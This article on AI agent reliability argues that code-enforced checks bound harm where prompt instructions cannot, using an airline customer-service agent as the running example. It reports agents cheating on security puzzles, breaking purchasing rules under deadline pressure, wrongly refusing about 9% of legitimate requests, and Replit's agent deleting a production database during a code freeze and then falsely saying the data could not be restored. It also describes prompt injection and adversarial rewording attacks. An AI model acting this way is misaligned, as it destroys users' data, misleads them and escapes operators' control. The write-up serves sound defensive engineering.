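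Whether failures fall fast enough depends on the standard the agent must meet. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and the rate halves every year, it will take nearly seven years to reach one in a thousand. The airline would then need about 3,000 runs without a failure to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, and would have to repeat the test for each new version. Operators also tend to give better agents more work. If the number of jobs doubles whenever the failure rate halves, the number of failures stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its output, so an operator who removes the reviewers because the model has improved also raises the standard it must meet.

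Customers have not always received the model that the operator tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how traffic was distributed. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third caused the software that picked the most probable tokens to sometimes leave out the most probable one.

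Pinning the model version wouldn't have helped, because customers were already requesting the right version and the fault was in the software that ran it. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An airline would have had trouble spotting it too. If misdirected requests failed 20% of the time instead of the usual 10%, the overall failure rate would have risen to only 11.6% in the worst hour and 10.08% in early August.

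The next case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the underlying model stayed the same while Anthropic changed the product around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster, and reversed this after users complained.
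- A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive.
- A new line in the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is decent evidence that better models catch more mistakes, but the bug had already done its damage by then, and the drop caused by the new prompt affected both models.

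Both accounts come from Anthropic, the company responsible, and no outsider appears to have checked them in full. They are still strong evidence that silent changes happen, since Anthropic had little reason to invent them. Other developers may have had similar problems and said less. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and an operator can do the same on a smaller scale. A fixed check on cancellations helps because it applies the same rule whichever model, or broken version of a model, proposes the action.

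Whether the remaining failures are tolerable depends mostly on what the agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A better model makes such attempts rarer, but permissions and backups determine how much damage an attempt does. A good model may well be enough for an agent that only suggests flights.

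A better model can also make one layer unnecessary and leave another worth keeping. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the airline $400 and a staff review costs $2. Reviewing 5,000 requests costs $10,000. If the agent gets 2% of the requests wrong, the errors would cost $40,000, so review saves money if staff catch more than a quarter of the errors. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the errors would cost only $2,000, and reviewing every request would cost more than it could save. Checking in code whether a flight has already left costs almost nothing per request, so the airline should keep that check with either model.

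## Why an instruction in the prompt is not a constraint

An airline that doesn't want its agent to cancel partly flown trips can say so in the system prompt, or it can make the booking software reject such cancellations. The instruction only makes a wrong cancellation less likely, while the software makes it impossible, provided that the software's check is correct and the agent has no other way to change the booking.

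At any moment, there is a set of actions that the harness and its tools would carry out if the model proposed them. A constraint removes an action from that set, so proposing it has no effect. Examples include taking away the cancellation tool or giving the agent a login that can read bookings but not change them. An instruction, even one in capital letters with a threat attached, changes how likely the model is to propose each action but leaves the set unchanged.

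### How a system prompt works

The harness sends the model a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as system, user or tool. Software joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each message starts and what its role is. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, the application, not the model, sets these roles. A passenger who types "new rule from head office" is therefore still sending a user message.

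But the label does not enforce the policy. The model processes the policy and the passenger's message through the same computation, and it gives more weight to the policy only because its training has made that likely.

An instruction in the prompt makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it. A well-trained model may never, or almost never, break a particular rule when given one exact input at temperature zero, but customers keep supplying new inputs, and nobody can test them all in advance. A violation rate of 0.1% means that the agent breaks the rule in one in a thousand of the situations it meets, whether because of random sampling or the wording of the input.

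### How models learn to rank instructions

Instructions from different people can conflict, so AI companies train models to rank them. OpenAI's ranking starts with root rules, which are mostly prohibitions on serious harm and which nobody can override. System messages, which only OpenAI can send, rank next, followed by instructions from developers, instructions from users, and defaults such as tone. An airline that builds on OpenAI's models is a developer, so what most people would call its system prompt ranks at the developer level. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority grants it, as when a passenger asks the agent to follow the steps in an email.

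*IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), states the rule mathematically. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, Cᵢ is the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the highest role down, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after applying the rule to that role. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ is the overlap. If they don't, Bᵢ is the same as Bᵢ₋₁, and the lower role's conflicting instructions are ignored. Suppose the airline forbids cancelling half-flown trips. A passenger who asks for answers in Spanish should get them, because some responses satisfy both instructions. If she insists on cancelling a half-flown trip, no response satisfies both, so the agent should ignore her demand.

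A ranking of instructions by priority defines the right response, but the model still has to learn to produce it. Describing the ranking in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which introduced the idea, compared a system message that spelled out the ranking with training on examples of it, and found that training worked far better. *IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement from adding the ranking to the prompt.

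The training that Guo and colleagues used goes like this:

1. A language model writes a simple task with a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that can tell whether a response obeys the rule.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message designed to get the rule broken. It tries the message on the model in training and revises it after seeing the result.
3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times, and the program grades each answer.
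4. The training software adjusts the model so that answers like the ones that passed become more probable.

Some of the tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise earn full marks by refusing everything.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people actively trying to defeat it, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86%. These are deliberately hard cases put to one small model, so failures in ordinary use should be much rarer. Still, training reduced failures without eliminating them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target and acknowledges that "training can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors".

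The ranking is also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels. An airline that wants to rank head office above the station manager, and the station manager above check-in staff, would have to explain this in words and hope the model applies it.

Ranking instructions can only settle conflicts between them. If the agent cancels the trip because it overlooked that the flight was yesterday, the passenger hasn't tried to override anything, and a model that ranks instructions perfectly could make the same mistake.

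### How compliance fails

When an agent fails, the usual response is to add another instruction to its prompt. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe trying this at Salesforce while building an agent to reduce unused computing capacity. The agent had to find the setting that controlled how much processor time a service requested. A service could have several such settings in different places, and another setting often overrode the one that looked right. The team added instructions, examples and exceptions for each new arrangement until the prompt resembled "software written in English", but reliability did not meaningfully improve. Splitting the work among several agents and adding reviewer agents didn't make the results consistent either.

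Part of the problem may be that small error rates compound over a list of rules, as they do over a long task. If an agent follows each rule 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows all 20 rules in a list only 82% of the time. Sharma and Hegde add that every instruction competes with the others for the model's attention, so the rate for each rule may also fall as the list grows.

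Sharma and Hegde eventually gave the model less to do. It still interprets how a service's settings fit together, but a conventional optimization program now calculates the new values. Builds and automated tests then check the result. Instructions for special cases enter the context only when the agent needs them. Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically but give no measurements, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

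Agents follow vague instructions less reliably than precise ones. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an agent that helps people reflect and compared its behaviour with its system prompt. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told to avoid long responses, and 2.3 when limited to two sentences. The prompt also asked for gently challenging questions, which the agent asked only 1.2% of the time. The agent broke precise rules too, asking several questions at once in about 40% of its turns despite an instruction to ask one at a time. It also drifted further from the prompt as sessions went on.

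Instructions can also be lost in long sessions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Other harnesses replace old messages with a summary. The system prompt normally survives because the harness sends it again on every turn, but a restriction the user gave an hour ago might be lost. If a summary records that a customer wants to change her flight but leaves out "but don't book anything until I've spoken to my husband", the agent can break that instruction because it is no longer in the model's input.

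An agent can also break a rule stated in its prompt because it gives another goal priority. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company. The system prompt set low costs and quick delivery as goals and included an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor with the necessary certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the prompt described the regulation as one that "requires" certified vendors and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

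Compliance fell to 9% or less for every model when the prompt described the regulation without ordering anyone to follow it, added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small, and an employee then pleaded a deadline. Adding an order to obey the law "regardless of user request" brought one model back to 100%, while the other eleven ranged from 0% to 45%. The models had rarely lost track of the regulation, since 96% of the violations across all the experiments came with some mention of it.

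The prompt gave the models reasons to treat the rule as optional, which made violations more likely. Most of the models were open-weight, and none were from Anthropic. The results are good evidence that a competing goal can override an instruction, but they don't show how often this happens in an ordinary purchasing department.

Small changes in wording also affected compliance. One model's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine alongside the order, as if the fine were a fee for breaking the rule. Compliance fell sharply for two other models when "expects" became "recommends". A person might also read "recommends" as optional. A company can avoid some of these failures by writing its rules as plain orders and leaving out the penalties. But it can't control how customers phrase their requests, and Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request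 can lower an agent's accuracy.

Rewording a request can also hide that a rule applies to it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, on questions outside those jobs. On average, models failed to refuse 12% of the plainly irrelevant questions, and 71% once another model had disguised them as relevant. In one example, a booking agent refused a school exercise on fractions but answered it when it appeared as part of a "compliance audit".

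The last kind of failure begins with text the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. As *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts it, "a message is not inherently an instruction or data". The paper describes a company whose system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. The same email can be harmless information or amount to a request for those details, depending on what the user has asked the agent to do. In an attack called prompt injection, people can exploit this by planting commands where an agent will read them. No marker in the text reliably separates a command from a report of one, so the model has to judge from context, and it is sometimes wrong.

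An agent's memory can also lead it to violate an instruction in its prompt. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held withdrawn instructions. The agents chose the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials, even with an explicit prohibition in the prompt. Most of these failures came from one scenario, in which the rule against deleting backups had an exception for written approval from the head of information security. The withdrawn text in that scenario also included a statement that it took precedence, and the study can't separate the two effects. The rate in the other scenarios was 4.6%.

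### The argument that a prompt alone can't bound the harm

These failures support an argument with three premises:

- Agents follow instructions with some probability less than one.
- Agents act often.
- Some of their actions can't be undone.

The conclusion is that a prompt alone can't bound the harm, where a bound is an amount that the losses cannot exceed.

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and breaks a rule on 0.1% of them. That makes ten violations a day on average. If violations are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of a whole year without a violation, the company would need a violation rate of about one in 360 million actions. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 billion test actions without a violation, so the company would have no practical way to test whether a prompt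 was that good.

Most of the ten daily violations may be trivial. But if one violation in a thousand destroys something irreplaceable, the company should expect such a loss about once every 100 days.

The average daily harm is the number of actions per day, multiplied by the violation rate, multiplied by the average harm per violation. Better instructions reduce the violation rate, but they don't affect the worst possible harm, which depends on what the tools will carry out. An airline might tell its agent never to refund more than $500, or it might build that limit into the refund tool along with a daily cap of $5,000. With the built-in limits, wrong refunds can't cost more than $5,000 a day, even if the model is wrong every time. If the airline relies on the instruction alone, losses could in principle reach the full account balance.

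A limit enforced in code may also fail if the code has a bug. But a fixed check is deterministic, so an engineer who finds a gap can close it and confirm that it is closed. After rewriting a prompt in response to a violation, the engineer can only measure whether violations have become rarer.

The argument leaves room for prompts to prevent a great deal of harm. How much they prevent is a question for experiments.

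### How far a prohibition reduces violations

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 computer-security puzzles under three system prompts. One had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, said the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program searched every run for attempts to cheat, and a person settled their disagreements.

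| Rule in the prompt | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The standard rule prevented a little under half of the attempts, and the severe one prevented about three quarters. Neither reduced the share of puzzles that the models solved honestly. This is a large benefit for a few sentences of text. However, the severe version changed the tone, detail and threat together, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped.

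Results for single models are much less certain, because each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65% of the puzzles without a rule and on none with the severe rule. But a model that attempts to cheat 12% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of not attempting it on any of the 23 puzzles.

The prohibition also worked unevenly. The number of tasks on which models searched online for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which they looked in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have redirected some of the cheating. Cutting off the agents' internet access would have stopped these online searches entirely, but it would also have prevented the agents from looking up documentation, which the rules allowed. An instruction can permit those lookups while prohibiting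 searches for answers.

Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division ran a test closer to the work of a business agent (*AgentPolicyForge*, October 2026). They built simulated business systems with policies such as a maximum transfer amount or a requirement for two approvals. They had one model write requests designed to lead to violations, and gave the requests to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of allowed tools wouldn't have caught any of them.

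The researchers built the test from requests on which an agent without the policy had made a forbidden call, so without the policy, the agent carried out a forbidden action in 98.5% of cases. Putting the policy in its prompt lowered the rate to 14.8%, preventing about 85% of the violations. With the policy, the rate was 13.2% in a second set of systems that differed more from the ones used in training.

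The policy also made the agent refuse about 9% of legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of an airline's 10,000 daily requests would lead an uninstructed agent to break a rule. At the rates in the first set of systems, an agent with the policy would break a rule about 15 times a day and wrongly refuse about 870 of the other 9,900 requests. Ordinary customers are probably easier to handle than the test, so both numbers should be lower in practice. But a company that measures only violations could miss the wrongful refusals, which are the larger problem in this example.

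Shang and colleagues conclude that policy prompting leaves "substantial enforcement errors". To reduce them, they use a model judge, a separately trained language model that approves or blocks each action the agent proposes. The judge reduced the violation rate to about 8% in both sets of systems and refused fewer legitimate requests than the agent did. But its verdicts are also probabilistic, so it makes violations rarer without limiting how much harm they can do.

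### The Replit deletion

The Replit case that Rabanser and colleagues cite shows the difference between an instruction and a constraint outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the production database anyway. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did so with Replit's rollback feature.

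Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public reply and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also promised to give the agent better access to Replit's documentation.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation, not as a setting in the software. With separate databases, the agent might still run a destructive command during development, but the command would reach a development copy. The planning mode lets software enforce the freeze. The main facts are fairly secure, since both parties agree that the agent deleted the data and Replit had good reason to dispute this if it could. Why the agent did it is much less clear, because its own explanation is weak evidence.

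### Where an instruction may be enough

Adding simple text to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Lei and colleagues tested two such additions on agents that answered questions outside their jobs. One directed the model back to its system prompt and raised refusals of out-of-scope questions by up to 41%, for Llama-3.3 70B. The other directed the model to the core of the user's question and raised refusals by up to 23%.

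In English, that model had originally refused only 37% of irrelevant questions on average, with 70% for the plainly irrelevant ones and 4% for the disguised ones. If the 41% gain applies to this average, the model would afterwards refuse about 52% if the gain is relative, or 78% if it is in percentage points. That may well be good enough for an appointment-booking agent, which does little harm if it occasionally helps with fractions, but not for an agent that can delete patient records.

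Some requirements can only be put into words. No program can fully test whether an agent was tactful with a grieving passenger, or whether it offered a sensible alternative before mentioning the cancellation fee. Shang and colleagues make a similar point about company policies, which people often write in ordinary language without matching code. For such requirements, the realistic alternatives to an instruction are a model judge or a human reviewer. Agents may also be worst at following instructions of this kind. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, the agent obeyed only rules that could be graded, and none of the rules about its manner. This result comes from one agent in one setting, but it suggests that a company should read samples of its agent's conversations before relying on the prompt for tone.

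For reversible work, a low violation rate may be enough. If each of the ten daily violations costs $3 to put right, the total is about $11,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of building and maintaining a check. The calculation depends on someone noticing the violations while they are still cheap to fix. An airline could reasonably rely on the prompt alone for seat changes, because a passenger the agent moved by mistake can get her old seat back if she asks before somebody else takes it.

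## How fixed checks on actions work and what they cannot check

A deterministic check, the second layer of Kumar and Singh's scheme, takes a proposed tool call and the current system state and returns either allow or reject. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) write such a check as a function, g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}. The function does not call a language model or change the database.

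### What makes a check binding

A check limits an agent only if every action with consequences has to pass through it and the agent can't switch it off or overrule it. Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. If an airline puts a perfect check on `cancel_reservation` but also lets the agent send commands straight to the booking database, the agent can remove a booking without triggering the check.

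Engineers can put the check in the harness or in the tool itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes adding checks to the airline benchmark by changing the single function that already handled every tool call. A check inside the booking software is harder to get around and covers other agents and human staff. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, find it surprising that benchmark tools often leave the model to enforce even basic rules, such as the flown-flight ban.

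The check also needs data that the agent can't make up. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads facts directly from the database and never treats text in a tool result as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed doesn't affect the verdict. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs about code, and proved that the system allows only calls that satisfy the rules as written. The guarantee holds only if the database facts are accurate and every consequential call goes through the system.

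Engineers have to decide whether a call should proceed when the check on it crashes. Reddy and colleagues let it proceed, so that a bug in a check doesn't block good calls, while Sankar and colleagues block it. Letting the call proceed may be fine for a seat change, but it is risky for a refund, because anything that crashes the check, such as a missing field in an old booking, also removes the protection.

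### One cancellation, check by check

Suppose the passenger with the insured return ticket writes before either flight has left and says she is ill. The agent proposes to cancel the trip and refund $420. An airline that had built all the usual checks might run them in this order:

1. **Schema validation.** Code tests whether the tool exists and whether each argument has the right form. A refund of "about $400" fails here.
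2. **Ownership.** Code compares the customer who logged in with the customer named on the booking.
3. **Flown flights.** Code reads the status of every flight in the booking and rejects the call if any has departed.
4. **Order of steps.** Code searches the record of the run for an earlier lookup of the same booking. *Soteria* also requires the refund amount to derive from data that the lookup returned, so the model can't invent a figure.
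5. **User confirmation.** The harness shows the passenger the flights and the amount, and waits for her to press a button.
6. **Execution.** The harness records that the refund is under way and then calls the payment software. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the money went out, the record blocks a second refund.

Steps 5 and 6 follow Sankar and colleagues' design, in which each confirmation covers one exact call and works only once, so agreeing to add an extra suitcase can't authorize a cancellation.

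The ownership check is easy to get subtly wrong. In Hong and colleagues' version, the agent supplies the customer's ID as an extra argument, and code compares it with the ID on the ticket. An agent that copied the ID from the ticket would pass this check, so taking the ID from the login is safer.

The flown-flight check reads the database, so it works whatever the customer claims. In one benchmark task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that agents with an eligibility check handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one.

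### What happens after a rejection

The harness returns the rejection to the model in place of the tool's result, usually with a reason. If the agent skipped the confirmation, the reason might be that the customer has not yet confirmed this cancellation. The model can then ask her and, if she confirms, propose the same call again, and this time it passes.

Sometimes the agent has to take another step before a check will allow an action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a customer with a basic-economy ticket, and the policy doesn't allow the agent to change the flights on such a ticket. The correct solution was to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, but the agent tried to change the flights first and the check blocked it. If the refusal message names the cabin as the obstacle, the agent can more or less work out how to proceed.

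Sankar and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its call was blocked. They tested five Qwen models, ranging in size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 278 customer-service tasks. Some agents learned only that the call had not run, while others also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint. The fuller message reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but that difference could be due to chance.

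The recovery rate of 9.1% is low partly because many denied actions have no acceptable version. In about a fifth of the denials, the agent had already done the action or the policy prohibited it. Agents also sometimes get stuck. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

*Soteria* tries to prevent this by having the model write a plan before it acts. Software tests the plan against the rules, and after a rejection the agent can consult the plan's remaining steps. Sankar and colleagues instead wrote a program that searches for a similar call that the rules allow. It found one for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method, and typically took two milliseconds. They ran this search after the experiment, so nobody knows yet how agents or customers would respond to the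 corrections.

### Permissions and least privilege

A permission specifies which operations a login or program may perform on which data. An agent without permission to cancel can't make any cancellations, good or bad, whereas a flown-flight check distinguishes between the two. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The PocketOS agent's access token violated this principle because it covered all of the company's cloud storage.

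Permissions can be very narrow. In Sankar and colleagues' system, each one specifies a user, a resource, an operation, a maximum amount and a period of validity. For example, an airline could let its agent refund up to $500 on one passenger's booking within the next ten minutes. The system refuses any action without a matching permission, and it never allows certain operations, such as erasing audit logs.

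Sankar and colleagues tested their agents with read-only permissions on a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks. Direct attacks, in which the request itself contains the malicious instruction, succeeded 57.9% of the time without the system and 5.9% with it. But the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the system refused to register the patient, and most of the others needed a booking, a trade or some other change that the agents had no permission to make. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Least privilege for an agent whose job is to make bookings includes permission to make them, so the large loss mostly reflects read-only permissions that don't fit the job.

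### How many rules code can enforce

To find out how much of an agent's policy can be enforced by code, Hong and colleagues first reviewed how 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety state their rules. In 61% of them, the agent receives no rules. One such benchmark expects agents to refuse to forge a passport but never tells them that safety comes before obedience. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Only seven (9%) have rules specific enough for someone to check compliance from a record of the agent's actions.

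Unstated rules can also be inconsistent. In one benchmark, Hong and colleagues found a task in which the agent should say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another in which it should refuse to answer nearly the same question because answering would breach privacy. No check could satisfy both. The review's findings apply more to researchers than to companies, many of which have detailed policies, but they mean that most benchmarks can't show how well coded rules work.

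Hong and colleagues then took three sets of rules and looked for a way to enforce each rule in code. They considered six kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before a cancellation, compare the customer with the name on the ticket |
| Schema constraint | Reject output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
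| Information flow | Keep data about other passengers from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have code, instead of the model, obtain the customer's yes |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of the model's own |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. Of these, 88 (95%) needed only API validation, schemas, confirmations or templates. The other five needed temporal logic, which checks the order of events, or information-flow control, which tracks where data has travelled.

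The proportion was 42 of 51 rules for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. The medical rules are the weakest evidence because language models wrote them for the study. Leaving them out would raise the overall proportion to 86%. "Enforceable" means enforceable in principle. The team never coded ten of the medical rules because it lacked the expert knowledge they required, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

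The finding that rules about the order of steps are rarely necessary seems to conflict with *Soteria* and Sankar and colleagues' system, which both use such rules for the same airline. Different designs may explain part of the conflict. *Soteria* requires the agent to run a test for flown flights before it cancels, but a check that reads the flight status itself can enforce the ban on cancelling flown flights without such a rule. The second design is simpler, so less can go wrong.

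### What happened when researchers switched the checks on

In their last study, Hong and colleagues ran each agent with and without the coded checks. The full policy stayed in the prompt throughout.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
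| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no task had a violation. This result was guaranteed, because the same code blocked and counted violations. The rates without checks are more informative, since they show agents breaking rules that were in their prompts. On 50 medical tasks written to provoke violations, the violation rate was 62%.

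The rates may be somewhat too high. Some checks needed an extra argument, such as a customer ID, and Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe when the agent couldn't supply it. Such an agent may have been about to take the right action but lacked the evidence to prove it.

Success rose in every row, but the gain on the airline tasks could easily be chance, and for GPT-5 it was only one task. The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent are statistically significant. But the medical gain depends on which agents are used for comparison, because those with more basic tools and no checks had a 64% success rate.

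Sankar and colleagues found far fewer violations. Across 1,390 runs without checks, their small models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 2% of the runs. These models are unlikely to follow rules better than GPT-5. Sankar and colleagues probably found fewer violations mainly because they counted only calls that had taken effect, and couldn't test afterwards whether the customer had agreed to them. A company that compares violation rates from different studies or suppliers needs to know what each rate includes.

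With the checks on, none of the forbidden calls ran. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent received a denial with no explanation, a statistically significant drop. When the denial included an explanation, success fell to 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues ran each task once in each setup, with a Qwen model simulating the customer.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a much smaller pilot that checked an agent's answers instead of its actions. An 8-billion-parameter model searched documents to answer five questions, each of which required linking four facts. Without checks, it answered no questions in ten runs. Half of these runs stopped at a 12-step limit, and the rest continued until the model's provider cut them off. With checks on the form and content of its answers, the model was right in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other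 two.

The second attempt at each question was identical to the first, so the eight correct runs represent four questions. The version with checks also blocked identical repeat searches, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone may have stopped the endless loops. Over all 47 runs in the pilot, fixed checks led to eight of the nine corrected answers and required no extra model calls. The pilot suggests that checks can help even a weak model stop for a definite reason, but five questions are too few to show how often.

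### A permitted action can still be wrong

Suppose the passenger has two trips booked, one in May and one in June, both insured and neither begun. She asks the agent to cancel the June trip, but it proposes cancelling the May trip. The call breaks no rule, since it is well formed, she owns the booking, no flight has left, and the agent looked the booking up first. Only the confirmation screen can reveal the mistake, and only if it shows the date and she reads it. If she presses yes, the airline refunds the wrong trip.

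The checks compare an action with the airline's policy. The correct action also depends on what the passenger wants, which is in her message and not in the database.

The airline benchmark measures correctness separately. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a run succeeds only if the final state of the database is correct and the conversation meets certain written conditions. With every check on, GPT-5 still failed 30% of Hong and colleagues' airline tasks. *Soteria*'s best airline result was with Claude Opus 4.6, which broke no coded rule but still failed 12% of the tasks.

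Some of these failures may be things the agent didn't do. An agent that never calls a tool can't violate a rule about tool calls, so a company that tracks only violations would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. A check on a single call can stop the agent from acting but can't make it act later. *Soteria* can require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing to it, because it examines the whole plan in advance and checks for unfinished obligations at the end.

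The same gap appears when an agent combines several results. One of Afoud and Wu's questions led through several steps to Sebastian Cabot, the son of an Italian navigator who explored North America's east coast for England. The agent instead settled on a different Italian and then on James Cook. Each intermediate answer was a real name of the right type from a retrieved document, so it passed every check. Afoud and Wu write that a check passes anything wrong "in a way its predicate does not express", where the predicate is the condition the code tests.

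### Requirements that resist coding

Hong and colleagues sorted the rules they couldn't enforce into four groups:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should stay neutral in tone and avoid giving its own medical judgment.
- **Not making things up.** The airline agent should give customers only information that came from them or from its tools.
- **Conversational procedure.** The agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Code can easily control the order of tool calls, but not the order of questions in a free conversation.
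- **Common sense.** The agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

An engineer can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can test. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would stop the agent from volunteering money, but it would also keep the tool blocked when a stranded passenger writes "who is paying for my hotel?" For the procedure rule, a company could split the booking process into stages with a separate agent for each, but it would have to rebuild the system to enforce that one rule. If neither change is worthwhile, a model judge or a person has to apply the rule.

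All four groups involve what the agent says or how it interprets what others say, and text can do harm without any tool call. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. In Sankar and colleagues' attack tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the checks, and the agent didn't change any data in any of them. The harm came from its messages, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details on a false pretext. A response template can protect a few critical messages, such as the summary after a cancellation, but a customer-service agent can't use templates for everything it says.

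### Missing, wrong and outdated rules

Even when code can express a rule, someone has to write it correctly. For *Soteria*, this took a few hours per benchmark. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed them clause by clause. The team still found missing and incorrect rules while auditing its results.

A missing rule is hard to notice because no check fails when an agent breaks it. Sankar and colleagues had a language model look for violations that their checks had missed, and audited the 88 runs it flagged. Some were false alarms, but others involved parts of the policy that nobody had coded, such as a limit on the total extra mobile data a customer could buy. Afoud and Wu recommend using this kind of review during development and writing a fixed check for each mistake it repeatedly finds. In their pilot, the model judge caught an agent submitting a placeholder instead of an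 answer, and three lines of code were enough to catch the same mistake from then on.

A wrong rule can block good actions. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls their checks blocked with the benchmark's reference solutions. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while the check on baggage was right twice and wrong 40 times. Across the five checks they examined, 63 of 320 blocks stopped a call that appears in the reference solution.

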